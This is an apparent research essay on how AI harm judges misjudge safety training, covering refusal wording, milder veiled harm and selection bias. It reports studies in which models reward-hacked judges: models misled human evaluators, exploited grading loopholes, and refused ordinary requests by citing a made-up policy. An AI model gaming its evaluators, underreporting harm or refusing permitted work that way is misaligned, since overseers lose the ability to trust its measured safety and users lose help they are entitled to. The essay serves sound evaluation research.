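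Eiras and colleagues tried something closer to this by adding a long refusal and lecture after each answer. The share of harmful answers that WildGuard missed rose from 2% to 100%. The HarmBench classifier's share rose from 12% to 24%, and to 94% when the added text was much longer. ShieldGemma's share fell from 50% to 28%. The group designed the added text as an attack on the judge, and it changes both length and refusal wording, so these results probably overstate the effect of ordinary padding.

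Length can also increase false positives. Some detectors score an answer piece by piece as the model writes it and flag it once a score crosses a threshold, so they have more chances to flag a longer answer. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on such detectors, reports that on one benchmark most false positives came from the longest fifth of the safe answers. With such a detector, training that makes harmless answers shorter could lower the measured harm rate without making the model any safer.

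### Stock refusals

Safety training often leaves a model with a small set of standard refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers.

Stock refusals should be the easiest harmless answers for a judge to recognise. If they replace vaguer replies, the judge's false positive rate falls, as in the earlier example of flat refusals and cautious replies. Some judges mislabel less standard refusals. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals. If a developer counts compliance with harmful requests as harm, those mislabelled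 refusals are false positives, and training that made them more standard would lower the false positive rate.

Training can also move refusals away from the template. Zhang and colleagues argue that models easily lose stock refusals in later training, and they propose teaching models to explain why a particular request is harmful. These refusals discuss the dangerous topic, so a judge might wrongly flag more of them. In the refusal half of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, wrappers flipped at most 2.3% of an AI judge's correct verdicts, which suggests that the effect is modest. An effect of that size still matters when true harm is rare.

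Judges that only match phrases are much more fragile. Zhou and colleagues' list of refusal phrases correctly cleared 287 refusals, but flagged all of them when "Here is the information you asked for" was added to the start. New refusal templates cause the same problem even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. *INSEP* compares a phrase matcher with an AI judge on two protected models, using 500 harmful prompts. The two methods agreed on 88% of one model's answers but only 65% of the other's. The second model often replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking but was happy to help, and then gave no help. The matcher did not recognise this as a refusal.

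### Incoherent text

Some defences disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, which can garble its output. Experts would mark garbled text harmless, so a judge that flags it will have a higher false positive rate. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate was 43% on a model with one such defence, a "circuit breaker", and 6% on Llama 3 8B. These rates include all false positives, so they don't show how many came from garbled text.

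A judge that marks the garbled text as harmless is correct, but the measured rate then doesn't show that the model's output is garbled. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that some defences of this type brought the attack success rate to 0% while the model produced garbled output, so it uses a separate detector to count how often a model gives garbled answers to safe prompts.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* classifies incoherent answers separately and excludes them from its rates, which shrinks the denominator. If a checkpoint gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 are harmful and 400 are incoherent, the harm rate is 6% over all answers but 10% over the coherent ones. A developer should report both rates and the number of incoherent answers.

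### Judge prompts that ignore tone

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as two of their judges, with a different grading prompt for each. The first, a general prompt, asked whether the answer refused and whether it gave useful help with the harmful request. The second, which was shorter, told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, actionable harmful content. The flip rate for the token refusal was 19.9% with the first prompt and 1.7% with the second.

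The first prompt already included an explicit warning that an answer is still unsafe if it refuses and then supplies the details, so one such warning was not enough. The two prompts differ in several ways, and the experiment can't show which one mattered.

Many evaluators now include an instruction of this kind. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has an early version, which tells the judge to ignore ethical disclaimers and refusal statements. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts an answer that opens with a disclaimer and then gives the harmful content as a full answer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a similar rule, and one of its authors checked the judge against 624 answers they had labelled without seeing its verdicts. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) rewrote the prompt of a refusal judge after the judge wrongly counted partial refusals, and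 refusals followed by general information, as complete refusals.

Changing the prompt wasn't an option for Llama Guard 4, which ran in its own fixed format without a grading prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned. Telling a judge to ignore tone may work better, because it conflicts less with the judge's training than a new definition of safety would, but developers still need to check that it works.

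Combining judges also helps somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of three judges whose biases partly offset one another. This panel was less sensitive to apologies than most single judges, but apologies still affected its verdicts.

### The style-swap test

Zhou and colleagues recommend adding their wrappers to the answers under evaluation, scoring them again and reporting the flip rate next to the main result. For a before-and-after test, a developer can use the new checkpoint's own wording instead of a generic wrapper:

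1. Find wording that is common in the new checkpoint's answers and rare in the old one's, for example by counting the most frequent opening and closing phrases.
2. Make a copy of the old answers and add that wording, leaving the rest of the text alone.
3. Make a copy of the new answers and delete the wording. If nothing remains because the answer was only a refusal, keep the original.
4. Run the same judge, with the same prompt, on all four sets. Judge the unaltered sets several times to measure the noise floor.

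In the running example, suppose the new checkpoint starts every answer with a refusal sentence, which makes the judge miss one in five of the harmful answers it would otherwise catch but doesn't affect false positives. The four measured rates would be as follows.

| | Without the new wording | With the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 30.5% (as written) | 25.1% |
| New answers | 19.0% | 16.0% (as written) |

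The new wording lowers the measured rate by 5.4 points on the old answers and by 3.0 points on the new ones, which contain less harm for the judge to miss. The average of these, 4.2 points, is the share of the 14.5-point measured drop due to wording. The other 10.3 points are the average drop when both checkpoints' answers have the same wording.

Of those 10.3 points, only 7.0 come from real change, as the earlier split showed. The other 3.3 come from a further loss of sensitivity unrelated to the refusal sentence. The total is close to the true drop of 10 points by coincidence, so it should not be treated as the real improvement.

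The test needs no expert labels. The harmful content stays the same, so a change in verdicts beyond the noise floor comes from the wording. But without labels, the developer can't tell which verdict was wrong, because new wording can also correct an error. Experts could settle this by reading only the answers whose verdicts changed. The developer should also adjust for how often the new wording appears. If it appears in a fifth of the new checkpoint's harmful answers, adding it to every old answer exaggerates its effect about fivefold.

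The test isolates the effect of wording that a developer can add or delete. It can't detect a loss of accuracy caused by changed content, such as harm that has become less blatant. A sentence moved into a different answer may also fit badly, producing text that neither checkpoint would write, and the judge may react to the mismatch.

Changes in tone, length or structure are harder to swap because they require rewriting the whole answer, usually with another AI model, which may alter the meaning. For example, a rewriter might leave out a dangerous detail, and the developer would then mistake a change in content for an effect of style. Eiras and colleagues dealt with this by having a person relabel the rewritten answers. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how one attribute of a text affects the score an AI model gives it, uses rewrites of rewrites. Here, the developer would rewrite an old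 answer in the new style and then back into the old style. If the judge's verdicts on the original and the twice-rewritten version often differ, the rewriter is changing more than the style.

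## When training removes the easily recognised harm first

A judge can lose sensitivity after safety training even if it treats every kind of answer as it did before, because some harmful answers are easier to recognise than others. If the training mostly removes the easy ones, the remaining harmful answers are harder to recognise on average, and the judge misses a larger share of them.

The running example could have come about this way. Suppose each harmful answer is either blatant or veiled. Blatant answers openly provide what the user asked for. Veiled answers give usable help less obviously, for instance as two or three key steps inside a general discussion. At both checkpoints, the judge catches every blatant answer and half of the veiled ones.

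| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant answers | 240 | 40 |
| Blatant answers the judge flags | 240 | 40 |
| Veiled answers | 60 | 160 |
| Veiled answers the judge flags | 30 | 80 |
| All harmful answers | 300 | 200 |
| All harmful answers the judge flags | 270 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity falls by 30 points because veiled answers go from 20% of the harmful answers to 80%.

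Splitting harm by kind also shows where the measured drop comes from. When a harmful answer replaces a harmless one, the chance of a flag rises from the false positive rate to the judge's catch rate for that kind of harm. The difference is 0.95 for blatant answers and 0.45 for veiled ones, so

> change in measured rate = 0.95 × change in blatant rate + 0.45 × change in veiled rate

Blatant harm falls by 20 points and veiled harm rises by 10, so the measured harm rate changes by −19.0 + 4.5 = −14.5 points. The judge registers nearly all of the fall in blatant harm but less than half of the rise in veiled harm.

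No weight in this formula can be larger than one, so if the catch rates and the false positive rate stay fixed, the measured drop in points can exceed the real drop only when some kind of harm becomes more common. If training had cut the blatant answers to 40 and left the 60 veiled ones alone, sensitivity would still have fallen to 0.70, but the measured drop would have been 19 points against a real drop of 20. The percentage reduction can be overstated even when no kind of harm becomes more common. In the same example, if the judge had no false positives, the measured cut in harm would be 74%, when the real cut was 67%.

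Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described it in 1978, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). The paper gives the example of a pregnancy test, which would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. Many conditions are defined by a cut-off on a continuum, and tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the cut-off. When Usher-Smith and colleagues made a simulated disease rarer by lowering everyone's underlying value, the test's sensitivity fell and its specificity rose.

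Safety training that made all of a model's answers somewhat less harmful would have a similar effect, since the answers that were still harmful would be closer to the threshold. Specificity would also rise, which would lower the measured rate further. The accuracy of real tests doesn't always shift this way, though. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between how common a disease was and how accurate the test was.

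### How much more often judges miss milder harm

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) has a test set of 988 AI-written answers, which human annotators sorted by severity. For privacy invasion, level 1 answers only discuss the topic, level 2 answers give general instructions, level 3 answers give detailed ones, and level 4 answers give instructions that a reader could act on. The table shows the percentage of answers at each level that each of four judges caught. The last two columns apply the running example's change of mix, from 20% level 2 and 80% level 4 to 80% level 2 and 20% level 4.

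| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Sensitivity, old mix | Sensitivity, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 46 | 77 | 75 | 70 | 52 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 50 | 86 | 83 | 77 | 57 |
| ShieldGemma | 15 | 70 | 94 | 94 | 89 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 69 | 93 | 93 | 88 | 73 |

The new mix lowers these judges' sensitivity by 15 to 20 points, compared with 30 in the running example. The calculation leaves out level 1 because many experts would call those answers harmless. Yin and colleagues suspect this too, because adding level 1 answers to their own judge's training data made it perform worse on other benchmarks.

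Severity also doesn't quite measure how veiled a response is, since a calm, hedged paragraph can contain a complete recipe. Hate speech offers a closer comparison between blatant and veiled harm. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, and found that it caught 22% of hateful messages overall but only 6% and 7% in two collections of implicit hate. AutoMod performed far worse than current language models on the same task, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about AI judges.

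### Why veiled harm may grow

For years, developers mainly trained models to refuse harmful requests outright. A model trained this way tends either to refuse or to comply in full, and a judge can recognise both fairly easily. More recent methods teach models to give part of an answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

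OpenAI used a method of this kind for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the model learns to choose between answering directly, giving high-level guidance without operational detail, and refusing while suggesting something else. During reinforcement learning, AI graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Answers with minor violations of the safety policy lose only part of the safety score.

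That formula leaves some room for mild harm. With invented scores, a hedged answer that contains slightly too much detail might get 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.72. A flat refusal might get 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers good alternatives would beat both if the grader gave it more than 0.72 for helpfulness, so the method doesn't necessarily produce veiled harm. But it penalises a small overstep less than refusal training would.

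OpenAI found a change in the mix of mild and severe harm among unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Those models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. The severity of unsafe answers shifted in the same direction.

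The severity grader rated only answers that another AI grader had already marked unsafe. If that first grader missed mild harm more often than severe harm, the real shift would be larger than the published one. Human ratings avoid this problem. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written an answer rated 13% of the refusal-trained version's answers unsafe and 10% of the other version's. The other version had a third fewer answers in the worst category, a larger drop than for unsafe answers overall, so borderline cases made up a larger share of its unsafe answers.

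Unsafe answers became less common overall in these ratings, so the ratings are evidence that milder harm made up a larger share of unsafe answers, but not that it became more common. The closest result to an increase was a small loss of safety in the controlled experiment, on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures there were probably low in severity. They did not test whether graders miss more of the milder harm.

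Combining the two sets of results gives a rough estimate of the loss in sensitivity. If GPT-4o judged the biological answers and caught low-severity ones as often as it caught Yin and colleagues' level 2, its sensitivity would be about 7 percentage points lower on GPT-5's mix of severities than on o3's. If it caught them only as often as level 1, the loss would be about 20 points. The two severity scales don't match, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

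Racial bias is a clearer case of one kind of harm falling while a subtler kind rises. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained to be helpful and safe. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Training cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit ones. Chance would give 50% on the implicit prompts.

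Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model reads "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours, so the prompts don't trigger its safety training. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama models through training and found that explicit bias fell while implicit bias stayed about the same. A developer who tested only explicit bias would have thought the training very successful. Both experiments used separate prompts for each kind of bias, and neither involved requests for dangerous help, so they are only a parallel to the running example.

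The amount of veiled harm also depends on the instructions given to experts. *When Do Model Internals Help?* counts partial help as harmful if a reader could act on it and counts broad discussion as safe. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) has a separate label, "deflected", for answers that engage with the request but stay general. Many hedged answers count as harmless under rules like these, so a judge is right to clear them. If a stricter rule counted them as harmful, the judge would have missed them, and its sensitivity would fall further after training.

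### Correcting by kind of harm

The style-swap test would find no problem in the running example, because the judge reacts only to content. After ruling out wording, the developer could wrongly conclude that the whole drop was real.

Catch rates for each kind of harm are more useful, because in this example they are the same at both checkpoints. But even a developer who knew all the judge's error rates exactly couldn't work out the separate amounts of blatant and veiled harm at the new checkpoint from its one measured rate. A measured rate of 16.0% fits the true mix, but it also fits 11.6% blatant harm with no veiled harm, or 24.4% veiled harm with no blatant harm.

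Experts can settle this by sorting the answers the judge flagged. Among the new checkpoint's 160 flagged answers, they would find 40 blatant, 80 veiled and 40 harmless. Dividing each harmful count by the judge's catch rate for that kind of harm gives 40 ÷ 1.00 = 40 blatant answers and 80 ÷ 0.50 = 160 veiled ones, for the correct total of 200.

The catch rate of 0.50 for veiled answers can't be calculated from the flagged answers alone. The judge flagged 30 veiled answers from the old checkpoint, but it also cleared 30, which are scattered among 695 cleared answers. Experts have to read a sample of the cleared answers and sort the harmful ones by kind. A random sample of 100 would contain about four veiled answers.

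Existing collections of expert labels often lack these cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests and found that judges' accuracy varied with the topic. To save labour, the researchers labelled only the answers that an automatic judge had flagged. Their data can show how often that judge's flags were wrong, but not which kinds of harm it missed.

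The kind of harm that matters most after training may also be rare before it. Even if experts labelled all 1,000 old answers, they would have only 60 veiled ones to estimate the catch rate from. If the judge caught 30 of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be roughly 0.37 to 0.63. The new checkpoint's 80 flagged veiled answers would then imply about 128 to 214 veiled answers in total, and a real drop of 5 to 13 points. The method gives no estimate for a kind of harm that the judge never flags.

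The correction also assumes that the catch rate within each kind stays the same, and "veiled" covers a wide range. If training makes the veiled answers subtler, so that the judge catches 40% of them, it will flag 64 of the 160. Dividing by the old rate of 0.50 gives 128, and the developer will calculate a drop of 13.2 points when the true drop is 10. Finer categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer answers, and people find them harder to apply. Yin and colleagues had three or more annotators sort the same answers by severity and found moderate agreement, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

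An AI model could do the sorting more cheaply. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how specific and usable any harmful content was, separately from whether the answer was a refusal, and then looked for harmful detail in the apparent refusals. A model used this way may miss the same veiled harm as the judge, so experts would need to check its sorting too.

Medical statisticians have a way to test whether the categories are good enough. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, used records of 1,781 women to model how a cervical smear test's accuracy varied with features such as age and study setting. A developer could do the same with the harmful answers from both checkpoints, predicting whether the judge catches each one from its kind and its checkpoint. If the catch rate for answers of the same kind still differs between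 checkpoints, the old catch rates don't carry over. But this test needs expert labels on the new checkpoint's answers, including those the judge cleared, and the developer could use those labels to estimate the new sensitivity directly.

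## When the judge's verdicts drive the training or the test

In the examples so far, the judge only graded answers. Developers may also use its verdicts as the reward in training, to choose which checkpoint to release, or to choose the test prompts, and the verdicts then influence which answers the judge later grades. Each of these uses favours answers, checkpoints or prompts on which the judge's mistakes make the training look better than it is.

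### The judge as a source of reward

If a judge's verdicts supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a harmful answer that the judge clears earns the same reward as a harmless one. The old checkpoint in the running example gave 300 harmful answers, and the judge flagged 270 of them. If training replaced every flagged answer with a refusal and changed nothing else, the true harm rate would fall from 30% to 3%. But the judge had cleared the 30 harmful answers that remained. If it cleared them again, its sensitivity on the new checkpoint would be zero, and the developer would see no sign of the remaining harm.

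Training can also make the kind of answer the judge misses more common, particularly when the reward depends on helpfulness as well as safety. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets more reward without the improvement that the reward is supposed to measure.

An early measurement of how this affects an evaluator's accuracy used human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on two tasks, with rewards that imitated human judgement. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on either people's ratings of such arguments (the task-specific reward) or users' preferences between chatbot replies (the general reward). In programming, the model wrote code to solve a problem and earned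 a reward if the code passed the problem's two simplest tests, because the group had found that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

Evaluators then graded answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each argued answer and ten for each program. They didn't know which checkpoint had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. Both tasks have known right answers, so the group could count the evaluators' mistakes. It measured approval of wrong answers only on the roughly 100 questions per task that both checkpoints got wrong, so a change in the evaluators' accuracy could not come from the new checkpoint failing on different questions.

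| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Errors caught, before | Errors caught, after | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% | 52.1% | 14.3 points |

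Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. If we treat errors as the counterpart of harm, the share of errors caught is the evaluators' sensitivity, which fell from 59.0% to 34.9% with the task-specific reward. If a harm judge's sensitivity fell the same way while its false positive rate stayed at 5%, the measured harm rate would fall by a third, from 21.2% to 14.0%, even though the true rate had stayed at 30%.

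The evaluators worked as hard on the new answers as on the old ones, but the wrong answers had become harder to spot. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on a few tests of their own. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

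Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for true correctness and had people evaluate its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So the evaluators' loss of accuracy came mostly from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators were people working under time limits, and they judged correctness rather than harm. The figures therefore show that a loss of this size is possible, but they can't be used to estimate the loss for an AI judge of harm.

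*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) also casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models never saw the passage. The training program had also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so the model could learn only to sound right. When they reran the general-reward setting with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. The newer model may explain some of this, since the hacking was also absent when they trained it on the cut passages, although accuracy then stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reward or the programming task. Wen's group replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because busy human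 raters can't check long passages either.

A harm judge usually receives the whole request and the whole answer, which is closer to the corrected set-up. But it often can't determine whether a described procedure would work, so it may still miss part of what makes an answer harmful.

### AI judges as the reward

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar loss with AI judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other judges, which were not used in the training, grade the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge rejected, and Youden's J.

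| Judge | Errors caught, before | Errors caught, after | J, before | J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 35% | 9% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 23% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 43% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Panel that accepts only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 56% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. The panel's catch rate fell to 35% on average across the three. In a control that rewarded only correct final answers, the judge's pass rate did not diverge from true accuracy. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, the imperfect reward caused the problem.

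The size of the effect depended on how often the model was wrong. Zhou had forced the model to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. When it could reason first, and got 76–88% of the problems right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. The same limit applies to harm, since the measured-rate formula can be rearranged as

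> true rate − measured rate = (1 − sensitivity) × true rate − false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The right-hand side is largest when the judge catches nothing and makes no false positives, in which case it equals the true rate. If 4% of answers are harmful, training against the judge can hide at most 4 percentage points of harm, which would be all of it.

Reward hacking also does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of the five runs showed the effect. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges in 36 main runs. They looked for 14 known tricks, such as answering with a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", which some judges mark as correct. In the three runs that started from a model that did not already use these tricks, none of them spread. Before the other 33 runs, the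 group taught the model to use the tricks occasionally, and one or more then spread in 12 runs. All 12 used hard problems, which the untrained model solved about one time in six.

In each of the 12 runs, the first trick to spread had the highest product of two rates: how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. A trick that the judge always accepts does not spread if the model never tries it. A developer could apply this check before safety training by sampling the old checkpoint's answers, counting those that refuse and then help anyway, and measuring how many of them the judge accepts.

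Something similar to the result for hard problems could plausibly happen in safety training. A model can always refuse, so it can easily earn a reward for harmlessness alone without fooling the judge, as it could on easy mathematics problems. If the reward also requires the answer to be helpful, as in the training OpenAI used for GPT-5, a refusal earns little, and a harmful answer that the judge passes as harmless could earn an unusually high reward, as a trick does on a hard problem. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

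There is less evidence from safety training itself. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini helped build the cleaned training data and also scored the results. Two authors labelled 100 answers it had judged harmful and 100 it had judged safe, without knowing its verdicts or the training method. They disagreed with the judge on 14 answers, and in 13 of these the judge had called a harmful answer safe.

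The paper may be wrong to conclude that its harm rates are mild underestimates and that this bias makes its reported improvements conservative. If 13% of cleared answers are harmful, a method with a measured harm rate of 10% has a true rate of about 22%. The reported improvement is conservative only if the judge misses the same share of harm under each method. The judge also leaves the harmful answers it misses in the training data it cleans, so a model trained on that data could learn to give more answers of that kind.

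*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also used AI judges for both reward and evaluation. Three of its authors rated 150 answers without knowing which model or training step each came from, and the evaluation judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The paper cites this as support for using the judge to track relative changes during training. But the 150 answers were pooled from all 11 models, so the judge could have worked well on early answers and worse on late ones without the overall figure showing it.

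### A test judge kept out of training

The usual remedy is to measure the result with a judge that was not used in training. If the model has learned to exploit the training judge's quirks, a different judge should not share all of them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the two sets of scores stayed close together.

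The group also measured the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected. For the weak judge on medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% over the training. Some of that growth may come from chance reversals of the judge's verdicts, which make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A separate judge can still fail if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to label training data for smaller judges, rewarded models with the smaller judges' scores, and tested the models with gpt-oss-120b. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning, their scores reached the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the smaller judges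 had learned to reason by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too.

The group then read 100 answers from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. The model had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing a made-up policy, and to add a note saying that the refusal was correct. Changing the grading prompt to target this pattern did not help. GPT-4.1, an outside judge, preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. These judges scored general quality. A harm judge would be right to mark a needless refusal as harmless, but an answer that praises its own safety could mislead it too.

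Using several judges for the reward doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhou trained a model against the panel of three, a Qwen3-14B judge that hadn't been used for the reward accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. In that experiment, it helped to make the judge write down its own solution before using the model's. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer, and 1% when it had to commit to an answer first. This works for mathematics problems, which have one right answer. There is no such check for whether a response to a request is harmful, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

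The test judge should therefore come from a different developer than the training judge, and should not have scored, labelled or filtered any of the training data. Even then, agreement between the two judges is weak evidence that both are right.

### Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training, or train several versions with different settings, and release the one that scores best. If the judge recognises harm less reliably in some versions than in others, this choice favours the version whose harm it misses most often. For example, if three checkpoints have the same true harm rate of 20% and the judge has a specificity of 0.95 on each, the checkpoint on which the judge has the lowest sensitivity will tend to score best.

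| Checkpoint | True harm rate | Judge's sensitivity | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.90 | 22% |
| B | 20% | 0.75 | 19% |
| C | 20% | 0.60 | 16% |

The developer releases C and reports a rate 6 points lower than A's, though all three models are equally harmful. Choosing by measured rate can also reject a better model. If further training brought A's true rate down to 15% and its sensitivity stayed at 0.90, its measured rate would be 17.75%, and the developer would still choose C. A's true rate would have to fall below 12.9% for the developer to choose A.

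This can happen even if the judge never supplies a reward, as long as training produces checkpoints that differ in style or in the kind of harm they contain and the judge's verdicts decide which one is kept. Zhou tested selection without any training by having a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and letting the judge pick one. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true rate. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

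Chance adds a smaller bias of the same kind. If ten checkpoints all have an expected measured rate of 22% and each answers 1,000 prompts, the lowest of the ten rates will be about 2 points too low on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias but not the judge's error, because C's measured rate would again be about 16%.

In every run of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have trained to the end. But the medical model trained with the weak judge scored highest on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical answers, at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), also on medical and science questions, likewise found that the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's rose together at first and then diverged.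 It proposes removing a random 30–50% of the grading criteria at each training step, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

If developers must choose a checkpoint by a judge's verdicts, they should use one judge and prompt set to choose it and a different judge and prompt set for the reported result. They should also report how many checkpoints they compared. When two or three finalists differ by only a few points, it is better to decide using expert labels on each than the judge's ranking.

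### Testing on prompts that the judge flagged

Developers sometimes build a test from prompts that drew a flagged answer from the old checkpoint. This saves money, because most prompts in a general collection draw harmless answers both before and after training. But the old checkpoint's flagged rate on such a test is 100% by construction, and some of those prompts drew a flagged answer only by chance.

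In the running example, the judge flagged 305 of the old checkpoint's answers, of which 270 were harmful and 35 harmless. Suppose the developer reruns the old checkpoint on those 305 prompts, the same 270 prompts get harmful answers again, and the judge's errors on the new answers are independent of its earlier ones. The judge then flags 90% of the 270 harmful answers, which is 243, and 5% of the 35 harmless ones, which is about 2. The measured rate of harmful answers on these prompts has fallen from 100% to about 80% without any training.

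Campbell and Stanley, who described instrumentation, also list this problem, calling it statistical regression. A group chosen for an extreme score tends to score less extremely the next time, because the first score was partly due to chance.

The fall is smaller if the judge's mistakes repeat. In the version of the example with blatant and veiled harm, the judge again flags all 240 blatant answers and half of the 30 veiled ones it had flagged, so the re-run produces about 257 flags, a fall of 16 points. The fall is larger if the old checkpoint's answers vary from run to run. If only 80% of the 270 prompts draw a harmful answer again, and the 35 others still draw harmless ones, the judge flags about 199 answers, a fall of 35 points.

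The remedy is to run the old checkpoint again on the selected prompts and compare the new checkpoint with that second run, because any fall in flagged answers between the old checkpoint's two runs can't be an effect of training. Suppose the new checkpoint gives a harmful answer to two-thirds of the prompts that previously drew one, and the judge catches 60% of those answers, as in the running example.

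| On the 305 selected prompts | Old checkpoint, original run | Old checkpoint, fresh run | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 270 | 270 | 180 |
| Answers the judge flags | 305 | about 245 | about 114 |
| Measured harm rate | 100% | 80% | 37% |

The developer reports a fall of 63 points without the control and 43 points with it. The real fall on these prompts is 30 points, from 89% to 59%. The control therefore removes the effect of selecting the prompts but leaves the effect of the judge's lower sensitivity on the new answers.

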